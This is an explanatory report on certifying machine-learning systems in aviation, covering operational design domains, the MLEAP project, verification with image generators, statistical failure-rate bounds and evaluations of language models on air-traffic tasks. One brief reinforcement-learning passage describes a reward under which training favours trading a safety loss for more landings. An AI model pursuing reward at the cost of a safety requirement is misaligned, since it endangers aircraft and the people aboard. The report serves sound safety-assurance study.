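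If the landing aid fails only when low sun, wet tarmac and long distance occur together, these tests have a one in five chance of including that combination. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 tests. Some planned tests will also be impossible, such as heavy rain with perfect visibility, and engineers must replace them with tests that still cover the other pairs.

Even full coverage includes only the conditions someone listed. If nobody listed tyre marks, a team could test all 15,625 combinations without including a heavily marked runway. One image per combination is also a small sample, since thousands of different runways and views fit each combination.

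### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues published a method in January 2026 that derives an ODD from recorded operating conditions. It gives every possible condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$ for its closeness to each recording $i$. The score is 1 at the recording itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The program then combines the scores:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

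If two nearby recordings give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The program uses held-back recordings to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of genuine conditions, such as 10%. If engineers supply conditions that are outside the ODD, the program narrows the influence of nearby recordings until those conditions score low.

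The team tested the method on two simplified versions of ACAS X with known ODDs, one with 622,110 recorded conditions and the other with 385,925. Over 99% of the test points that the method accepted were in the true ODD, but it accepted only 59% and 46% of the points in that ODD. It missed the rest because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

The team also excluded one region. A simpler method, which draws the smallest convex shape around the recordings, wrongly accepted 55% of test points in that region. The new method wrongly accepted 4%, or about 0.6% when given examples of what to exclude.

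The method therefore errs on the side of caution, at least when it has plenty of data. In a test with five parameters, few recordings and one fixed threshold, its overlap with the true ODD was at most 3% with the default width setting and up to 59% with another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues also acknowledge that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If aircraft often flew in a dangerous condition, the ODD would include it.

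The engineers must still choose the parameters, so the method can't reveal that they failed to record one, such as the angle of the sun. If a team derives the ODD from the same recordings it uses for training, the training data will match the ODD almost automatically, so comparing the two will no longer reveal missing conditions.

### What MLEAP tried

EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to meet the agency's learning assurance objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union, according to EASA. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells software for checking neural networks, did the work. Their conclusions do not commit EASA. The *MLEAP Final Report* describes three use cases.

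| Use case | Target | Source of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Turning air traffic controllers' speech into text | No more than 10% of words wrong | Written transcripts |
| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | 95% accuracy | Labelled images |
| ACAS Xu | Reproduce the lookup table completely | The table |

The speech target shows how a measurable requirement can miss what matters. Getting one word wrong in "descend to flight level eight zero" gives an error rate of 17%, whether the word is "to" or "eight". The consortium found that such gaps are common, because standard accuracy measures often don't reflect what the whole system needs.

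The consortium examined the data for *representativeness*, meaning that conditions appear in realistic proportions, and *completeness*, meaning that the data include all relevant conditions. The two can conflict. If one landing in 1,000 is on snow, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten snowy ones, which may be too few to learn from. Adding 990 more would bring snow to 9% of the set, about 90 times its real share.

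The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. It then tried methods that measure how varied the data are, map the data in fewer dimensions, or check how much of a network the data activate. Some gave useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech were unhelpful. No method measured completeness or representativeness separately from other aspects of data quality, and none was good enough to use alone.

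EASA's full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), concludes that data quality management is "at a low degree of maturity". The consortium found no ready-made way to set clear data requirements before collection, because engineers can't measure what is missing from a dataset unless they know everything that should be in it and how often it occurs. The consortium suggests that developers document how they addressed each factor and let experts judge whether that is enough, so a regulator would receive a reasoned argument rather than a measurement.

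For generalisation, the consortium tested mathematical *bounds* on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest applies to a model chosen from $N$ possible ones using $n$ independent examples. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error bound for a model with 100 parameters of 32 bits each is about 11 percentage points above its training error. For a network with a million such parameters, the margin is over 1,000 percentage points, which is meaningless because no error rate can exceed 100%. In the consortium's experiments, bounds could similarly be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Such bounds also assume that new data come from the same conditions as the training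 data, so they can't make up for a poor ODD.

The consortium compared statistical tests, formal methods and empirical methods such as field trials for assessing robustness. It found that most formal proofs were still local and that statistical tests covered only the samples chosen. It considered field trials and expert judgement suitable mainly for less critical uses, and recommended combining all three kinds of method.

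### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a network to generate images of a runway, to try to avoid having to define one. Their example aircraft, a Cessna 208B, steers along a runway at 5 metres per second using TaxiNet images from a wing camera. They collected 10,000 images in a flight simulator, along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels.

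The team used a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given position and heading, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from simulator images. The generator has two more inputs for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Because the solver needed a simpler design, the team then trained a smaller network to copy the generator and connected it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, as in the solver competition's taxiing questions.

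The proof took four steps:

1. The team divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a solver calculated the range of steering angles that the controller could command for any image the generator could draw there.
3. From this range, the team worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that points 2 to 3 degrees away from the centreline, for example, drifts sideways by 17 to 26 centimetres a second.
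4. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards. They also proved that an aircraft that starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

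The proof is again limited to images the generator can draw. The team also trained a generator that mostly drew views between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have left out many ordinary views of the runway, and the solver would have given no warning. To detect such gaps, the team measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could draw. The generator they chose did much better on this test, but the test can't reveal conditions that are also missing from the training images, such as rain or another airport.

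The team also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after their first results, because the generator often drew faulty images at the extremes. They report that this barely affected the match with the training images. But people still had to judge which images counted as a runway, the judgement the generator was meant to replace.

The proof is also limited by its small images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, note that the originals were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels. Each original contained almost 1,700 times as many numbers as an image in the proof, so the result doesn't extend to a controller that uses the full camera image.

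*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that designers give generators extra inputs to produce varied images, but a proof needs a tightly limited set of images tied to physical conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore uses physical quantities, such as lighting, as the extra inputs. Engineers can then review the range of conditions that a proof covers, much as they would an ODD. On taxiing images held back from training, the new model had an average pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the earlier generator of about the same size.

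Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof, but they tested their verification method on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. Using an earlier greyscale generator, they resolved all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. The previous method had left 3,868 unresolved. Most of the failures occur because the car has too little room to stop even with full braking, which is true of about 32% of the starting states. With their own colour model, they resolved just over 80% of the cells. They acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and they have tested their models only on simulated images.

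*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does without a generator. It estimates from data how often the vision network makes each kind of error, with confidence intervals, and uses these probabilities to analyse the whole system. This avoids having to define every image, but the estimates are still reliable only if the data are representative.

### Explanations as evidence

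An explanation of an image network's output is often a map of the pixels that affected it most. These maps can help engineers validate requirements by exposing assumptions they didn't know they had made. Suppose mechanics circle dents in crayon before photographing them, and the maps show that a damage detector responds mainly to the circles. The engineers would learn that their requirement should mention unmarked dents and that their training photographs are unsuitable.

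A sensible-looking map is much weaker evidence that the requirement or the network is right. If the landing aid mistook a motorway for a runway, the map might neatly highlight the motorway's edges. Each map also covers only one image and can't show which conditions are missing from the operational design domain (ODD).

The MLEAP consortium considered a similar property, which it calls *relevance*. It rated statistical tests unsuitable for assessing relevance, and formal methods suitable only when combined with empirical assessment, which here means expert judgement. Explanations are therefore useful for finding mistakes in requirements, but they don't provide the missing definition of a runway.

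### Which approaches lose most

Being unable to specify the behaviour limits proof more than any other method. A solver can't check a set of images that nobody can define, so engineers can only check small changes to individual photographs or whatever images a generator can produce. It also weakens learning assurance considerably, because developers can still control how they collect data and train the model, but they can't show that the examples cover everything the requirement should.

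The difficulty of defining the required behaviour affects run-time monitoring less when an independent sensor can measure the hazard. For example, a monitor that uses satellite navigation to check the distance from the centreline doesn't need a definition of a runway. Detectors of unfamiliar images are affected more, because their measure of what is familiar is based on the same incomplete examples.

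Confining AI to less critical functions is the approach least affected when the required behaviour cannot be fully written down, because it depends on mistakes being harmless. A person can also check each output without a written definition, since people can recognise a runway without being able to define one.

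## Whether testing can show the failure rates that aviation requires

Engineers can count a landing aid's mistakes without first specifying what a runway looks like. In principle, a long enough test would show how often the aid fails, whatever software it uses. But regulators allow such low rates for the worst failures that the test could take thousands of years.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit $r$, engineers need a test that a system exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

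$$e^{-rT} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The table applies this to the limit for each grade of severity.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
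| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

These are the shortest tests that would suffice. If the system fails once, the engineers need about $4.7/r$ hours instead. If they then correct the fault or retrain the network, they have a new system, and a strict statistician would start counting hours from zero again. The test conditions must also resemble those in service, since a billion hours over dry runways would not show how the system performs in snow.

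### The arguments of 1993

All of this also applies to software without machine learning. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could establish the failure rates aviation requires for any flight software. They considered several ways around the problem.

One approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Programs become more reliable as people remove bugs, so engineers can fit a curve to the improvement and predict the failure rate of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a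 second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another is redundancy. Three teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the probability of this is roughly 1 in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be anything up to about 1%.

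Testing can't show whether the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. A team that took this as evidence of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, over 300 times too low. To avoid this error, the team would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

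Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a perfect test. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will run for another $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, an observer should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50% and the chance of another million at about one in 1,000. Anyone who claims much better odds must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test.

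A good development process might supply those grounds, but Littlewood and Strigini show that its record is weak evidence. If a process has succeeded on all $n$ of its projects, the same kind of observer should expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Learning assurance doesn't yet have even ten successes in critical systems. Combining a good record with a long test helps, but in their analysis the improvement isn't dramatic.

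Separately written programs can fail together even when the teams never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to two neural networks processing images of a runway in fog.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that some people had used their argument to defend aviation's reliance on process. They never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A developer who only follows a standard may therefore miss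 chances to reduce risk.

Testing is more practical for some systems, such as those that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and a computer can test ten a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A network that estimates bearing wear after each flight is closer to this case than one that steers an aircraft.

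### Errors common enough to count

Learned systems often make mistakes that are easy to count in tests, unlike well-made conventional software, which fails too rarely. A detector that misses 1% of images will miss about 100 in a test of 10,000. If the images are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

A 1% miss rate is far too high for most safety functions, so designers combine many images. For example, a traffic detector might process ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and fail only if it misses an aircraft in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in any given five images is $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion, and five misses in a row would occur about once every 280,000 hours.

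But misses on neighbouring images tend to occur together. Let $q$ be the chance that another miss follows a miss. The 360 misses an hour then form $360(1-q)$ separate runs, and a fraction $q^4$ of these runs reach five. The rate is therefore

$$360\,(1-q)\,q^4 \text{ per hour}$$

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Runs of five or more misses |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Once in 280,000 hours |
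| 10% | Once in 31 hours |
| 50% | Every 5 minutes |
| 90% | Every 2.5 minutes |

All four detectors have the same score on individual images. Engineers can estimate $q$ from continuous recordings, but a single value of $q$ is also a simplification, since misses may be nearly independent on most flights and come in long runs on a few. Engineers could instead count the runs directly, but to show that runs of five occur less than once in 100,000 hours, they would again need 300,000 hours of recordings without such a run.

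### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works in the other direction, starting from the aircraft's safety target and deriving the miss rate a network may have. Its example is a system that uses a camera and a neural network to find "No Entry" signs at airports and warn the crew before they taxi past one. The pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure.

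The safety assessment allows 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, which leaves a limit of 2 in 10,000. At taxiing speed, the system has time to process 12 images before it is too late to stop, and it confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in each image, the requirement is

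$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i} \;<\; 0.0002$$

This holds for $p$ below about 0.124, and Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000, so a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough.

The formula assumes independent misses, and Pai acknowledges that successive images from a taxiing aircraft are not independent. Pai considers the assumption acceptable for setting requirements but not for checking that a network meets them, which requires realistic sequences of images. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. These signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, so the network could easily meet its 10% limit while missing signs at five times the permitted rate.

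A team could instead test the target for whole signs directly. By the zero-failure bound, confirming it would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs without a failure. That would require a lot of driving around airports, but it is quite possible. Encounters with the same few signs in the same weather wouldn't count as independent. Pai's analysis also leaves out false alarms and objects that resemble the signs, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

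### Generalisation bounds

A measured error rate describes the images in the test. A generalisation bound limits how different the error rate on new images is likely to be. The MLEAP project's bounds started from the training error and were of little use for large networks. Engineers can do much better with a test set that played no part in training. For $n$ independent test images and a margin $\varepsilon$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

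$$P\big(|\text{true error} - \text{measured error}| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The size of the network doesn't appear in the inequality. For a margin of 1.2 percentage points and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, Pai calculates that testing the sign detector requires 26,393 independent images. Pai calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for any data and so allows for the worst case. A standard approximation that uses the expected 10% miss rate requires only about 6,800 images.

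The bound becomes far too loose for very low error rates, because a margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as many images. At 95% confidence, a margin of 1 in 10,000 requires about 184 million images, whereas a test with no failures can show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 images. A margin of 1 in a billion would require about 1.8 billion billion images.

In two joint projects, EASA and Daedalean examined how such guarantees might support certification. The first studied generalisation, using visual landing guidance as its example. EASA called the project's report, published in March 2020, a first major step in defining learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project, which used traffic detection as its example. Generalisation guarantees would be one input to the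 safety assessment, alongside run-time monitoring and software that tracks objects from image to image.

According to the second report, no guarantee holds unless the inputs in service match those identified during development. Cima and colleagues also warn against careless comparison of models on the test set. Such comparison requires more test images. At 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, testing a single network requires about 18,400 images, while picking the best of 100 networks on the same images requires about 41,500.

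### Airbus's validation pipeline

*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), by Airbus engineers and researchers at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, applies statistics more broadly to a network used on the ground. The network predicts how close parts of a fuselage are to failing under load. It takes 26 inputs describing the loads, the location and the manoeuvre, and gives six *reserve factors*, one for each way a panel can fail, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (extremely low risk). Airbus wants such models to replace some slow simulations and expensive wind-tunnel tests.

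The pipeline has ten steps, with loops that send engineers back to improve the data or the model. Much of the first step deals with errors that would make later statistics misleading:

- The engineers spread their examples across the range of each input. The number needed to fill every combination grows exponentially, so they also merge inputs that rise and fall together. Even two levels for each of 26 inputs would give 67 million combinations, and three would give 2.5 trillion.
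- Where a measurement is uncertain, they can replace it with several values drawn from its likely range, so that the network doesn't treat it as exact.
- They scale the inputs with figures calculated from the training examples alone, to avoid leakage from the test set.
- They describe a position around the fuselage by the sine and cosine of its angle, so that the last position is next to the first and there is no sudden jump like the one in ACAS Xu's angles.

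Lacasa and colleagues argue that average error and a plot of predictions against true values are not enough to validate such a model. For instance, a predicted reserve factor that is too high could hide a weak panel, while one that is too low might only add unnecessary metal. The problem also suits statistics unusually well because engineers can simulate almost any case to get the right answer, which they cannot do for a runway on a foggy morning.

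### Searching for rare failures

Random tests spend almost all their time on situations that a good system handles easily, as Bak and Tran's simulations of vertical encounters did.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for failures deliberately. At each moment in a simulated encounter, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a turn by the other aircraft, an error in a sensor or a slow response by the pilot. It learns from each attempt which choices bring the aircraft closer together. So that it doesn't simply invent absurd events, it looks for the collision with the highest value of

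$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t)$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at time $t$. An event with a probability of 50% adds −0.7 to the total, and one with a probability of 1% adds −4.6. The search therefore favours collisions that need only ordinary bad luck.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X in 2015. It found plausible encounters, with one other aircraft and with several, that ended in near mid-air collisions, and it did so more efficiently than random simulation. Engineers can study such cases to improve the system. But the search does not give a failure rate, and when it finds no failures, it may have missed some.

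*Rare-event simulation* does estimate a rate. In one common form, importance sampling, engineers simulate from a distribution $g$ in which failures are frequent, then correct for having done so. Each failure counts only as much as its real probability $p$ justifies:

$$\text{failure probability} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

Suppose a system fails when a sensor error exceeds five standard deviations in one direction. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of this is about 1 in 3.5 million. Random simulation would need about 350 million runs to estimate that probability to within roughly 10%. If engineers shift the simulated errors so that half the runs fail, then correct each result for the shift, they need about 570 runs.

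This greatly reduces the computing needed but depends on knowing where the failures are. If another failure occurs in conditions that $g$ rarely produces, the estimate will probably be too low, with no sign of anything wrong. The estimate also depends on the probabilities in the simulator. If the real sensor errors have a standard deviation just 10% larger than assumed, the failure becomes almost ten times as likely. Engineers can measure everyday sensor errors well, but they have few measurements of the extreme errors that matter here.

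Littlewood and Strigini note that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging its results become more important. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a serious cause of failure, a trillion hours of simulated testing won't reduce that chance.

### What statistics can support at each level

At level D, where failures are minor, statistical evidence from a few thousand hours, or from the 15,000 encounters in Pai's example, can be enough to support a claim about the failure rate. Regulators would still want evidence of a sound process. Pai expects them to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components.

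At level C, statistics alone could also be enough, but only for some functions. A large fleet could collect 300,000 hours in a few weeks of shadow operations, but engineers would still need an independent record of the right answers. They would have one for runway position at an airport with radio guidance, but not for gliders that broadcast nothing.

At level B, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of failure-free testing before the system entered service, which isn't practical. It could instead test the parts of a redundant system separately. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and a monitor misses one mistake in 1,000, the combined system lets through one dangerous mistake in 10 million hours. About 30,000 hours of testing could support the first figure, and about 3,000 trials could support the second. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the network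 and monitor fail independently, and the manufacturer has to use the design to make the case that they do.

At level A, testing contributes even less, but proof could help by showing that a monitor has no faults, which testing can't do. A faultless monitor works on difficult inputs as well as easy ones, so engineers don't have to assume that it fails independently of the network. If they could justify 99.999% confidence that the monitor was faultless, and their doubts about it were unrelated to their doubts about the network, they could cut the expected rate of dangerous failures by a factor of 100,000. That figure excludes failures of the monitor's sensors and of the backup.

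A figure like 99.999% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini recommend collecting evidence about the probability that a program is perfect, but in 2011 they complained that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

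## Whether newer AI widens the gap or helps to close it

Most of the methods described so far are for networks with fixed weights that do one narrow job. Researchers are now trying large language models on radio messages and emergency procedures, and training control software by trial and error. Current assurance methods suit these systems even less well than they suit a runway detector. But language models can also write code, tests and proofs, so they might greatly reduce the work of verification.

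### The assurance steps that fail

Suppose a company builds a radio assistant that uses a large language model to read a transcript of each air traffic control message and show the crew the instruction it contains. The company would be unable to complete several steps of EASA's W-shaped process. It would have trouble at some of the same steps with control software trained by reinforcement learning and with systems that keep learning in service.

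| Feature of newer AI | Step that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No bounded input space | Writing the operational design domain, or choosing a region for a proof | A controller can say almost anything |
| Unknown training data | Checking the data, and keeping test examples out of the training set | The model's supplier does not disclose what it was trained on |
| No labelled right answer | Comparing outputs with known answers | Several different replies to a pilot may all be acceptable |
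| Behaviour that changes after approval | Freezing one version and verifying it | The supplier updates the model, or its weights change in flight |

There are also astronomically many possible images, but a solver can at least cover every slightly brighter or darker version of one photograph. Words have no comparable scale, because replacing "left" with "right" changes one word and reverses the correct answer, while "cleared to cross" and "cross" mean much the same. Engineers would have to decide which messages are equivalent before they could use a solver to prove anything about them.

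If testers don't know what a model was trained on, they may not notice that it has already seen the test material, which can spoil the test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked its models about 21 known software bugs without showing them the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. An aviation team that tested a model on published accident reports would have the same problem, and would lack the training records needed to check for overlap.

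### Language models on aviation tasks

Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 language models on a task close to the radio assistant's. The models had to identify the type of instruction and its critical details, such as the callsign and the taxiway, in each of 1,000 transcribed messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. GPT-5.1 did best on the strictest measure, getting the type and every critical detail right in 42% of messages. Most other models scored between 10% and 25%.

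A more forgiving score gives partial credit, with weights based on a survey of five licensed controllers, and the best model reached 0.69 out of 1. This score is hard to use in a safety assessment. If a controller tells one aircraft to give way to another, and the model identifies the first but not the second, it scores about 0.61, even though the crew wouldn't know which aircraft to avoid.

Frontier models usually got callsigns right, but several models correctly extracted fewer than one runway in five. Results were much worse with real audio. When a general-purpose speech recogniser supplied the transcripts, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.45 to 0.07. Chang and colleagues used the models without aviation training or worked examples, so a purpose-built assistant should do better. Some of the strict failures may also reflect labelling conventions that the models had no chance to learn.

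In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in the role of air traffic controller. Each model answered a pilot's real transmissions from a flight around San Francisco Bay, in a conversation of 36 turns. Because no transmission had a single right answer, the team compared each reply with the real controller's in several ways and had another language model grade it. They then checked that grader against a human expert.

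The models sounded like controllers but often got the operational content wrong. Errors also accumulated over a conversation. By the 24th turn of one, a model was habitually answering "Roger" and failed to hand the pilot over to the next airport. When the team replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the model gave the correct handoff and frequency. A test of isolated messages would have missed this fault.

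The team also tried to correct errors by adding rules to the model's instructions, with a pilot's help. The least detailed instructions worked best, and performance collapsed under the most detailed ones. In conventional software, a programmer can trace a new rule to the code and test it, whereas a new rule for a language model may disrupt behaviour that was previously correct.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, such as restarting a Cessna 172's engine in flight. The model read instruments and set switches while an imagined human flew. A run counted as successful only if the model reached every goal without breaking any safety rule. The team ran each task three times.

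| Model | Successful runs | Runs with no safety violation | Tasks on which all three runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (lowest) | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

In two thirds of the failed runs, the models achieved the critical result, such as a running engine, but left some other required step undone. They had no handbook or checklist and relied on general knowledge, which sometimes conflicted with the procedure for that aircraft. A real product would supply the checklist, so these figures probably understate what current models could do.

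The variation between runs is more troubling for verification. The totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least 21 of the 73 tasks. Under DO-178C, engineers expect a test that passes once to pass again when repeated. For a model like this, they would have to repeat each test many times and estimate a failure rate.

Some models fail at an earlier stage. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026) screened 66 language models on predicting an aircraft's flight and eliminated 67% of them for not complying with the test's protocol.

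EASA is doing its own research on language models and reinforcement learning. According to AVweb, the agency scheduled sessions on both at its AI conference in Cologne in September 2026, but the AVweb report includes no findings.

### Reinforcement learning and learning systems

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward instead of right answers. Suppose a program that sequences arrivals gets one point for each landing and loses 100 points whenever two aircraft come too close:

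$$R = \text{landings} - 100 \times \text{losses of separation}$$

A policy that gains 150 landings but adds one loss of separation scores 50 points more, so training favours it even though a safety requirement would forbid it. Raising the penalty lowers the score of such a trade but does not rule it out.

Data management fails too, because the program generates its own training data by acting in a simulator. Engineers can't compare the data with the operational design domain before training starts, and a fault in the simulator affects both training and testing.

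Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, concluded that existing rules offered no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning. EASA has since included reinforcement learning in its draft guidance, although the first issue of ED-324 leaves it out. A trained system can still be easy to examine if it has stopped learning, like the controllers on InnoCube and Astrobee.

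When a system keeps learning in service, test evidence applies only to the weights it had when engineers tested it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong, they need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. If the system changed every week and they started again each time, they would need to check about 156,000 outputs a year. A language model that its supplier updates remotely would need the same repeated testing, though an aircraft maker can avoid this by insisting on a frozen copy.

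### Machine-written proofs of software

The optimistic case concerns conventional code, which engineers can prove correct but seldom do because of the cost. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 took many person-years of expert work. Language models could take over most of that labour:

1. Someone states the required property in a formal language.
2. The model writes a proof that the code has this property.
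3. A small, trusted program called a proof checker examines every step.
4. If a step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing formal proofs suits language models well, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that invents nonsense only wastes time. Nobody has to trust the model or know how it was trained.

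Results from 2026 support the argument. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports machine-written proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a set of programming problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The checker for Lean, a widely used proof language, accepted all of them. The team, which sells verification, says it doesn't yet know how far the result applies to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

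РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to turn existing software tests into formal specifications, then prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The work also uncovered bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. The proofs covered the compiled machine code, which would be valuable in aviation because DO-178C requires developers at level A to check any code that a compiler has added. But they covered only programs that do one thing at a time, so they would not have applied to the deadlock in Remote Agent.

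AI could also help to maintain proofs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes giving an AI agent a seven-year-old proof that no longer passed the latest version of the prover. He expected that repairing it himself would take several days. The code was in SPARK, a language designed for high-integrity software. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and credits the specifications already in the code with making the agent effective. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) also applies AI coding agents to security software in SPARK.

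None of these projects tested the method on avionics or spacecraft code. It should suit some of that code well, especially the small, conventional monitors, switching rules and backups used in run-time assurance.

### When to check the output and when to qualify the tool

To decide where AI may take part in safety-critical engineering, Tan divides a project into small units of work and assigns each unit one of five arrangements. The examples here apply these arrangements to the landing aid's monitor.

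| Arrangement | Why engineers can accept the result | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | A trusted program accepts each output | AI writes a proof of a stated property |
| Statistical check | A sample shows that few accepted outputs are wrong | AI summarises thousands of routine test logs |
| Human judgement | An authorised person accepts the draft, or writes the result with AI advice | AI drafts a safety argument |
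| Established tool | The tool has its own validation evidence | Engineers keep their existing compiler |
| No AI | People do the work | The safety team approves the hazard assessment |

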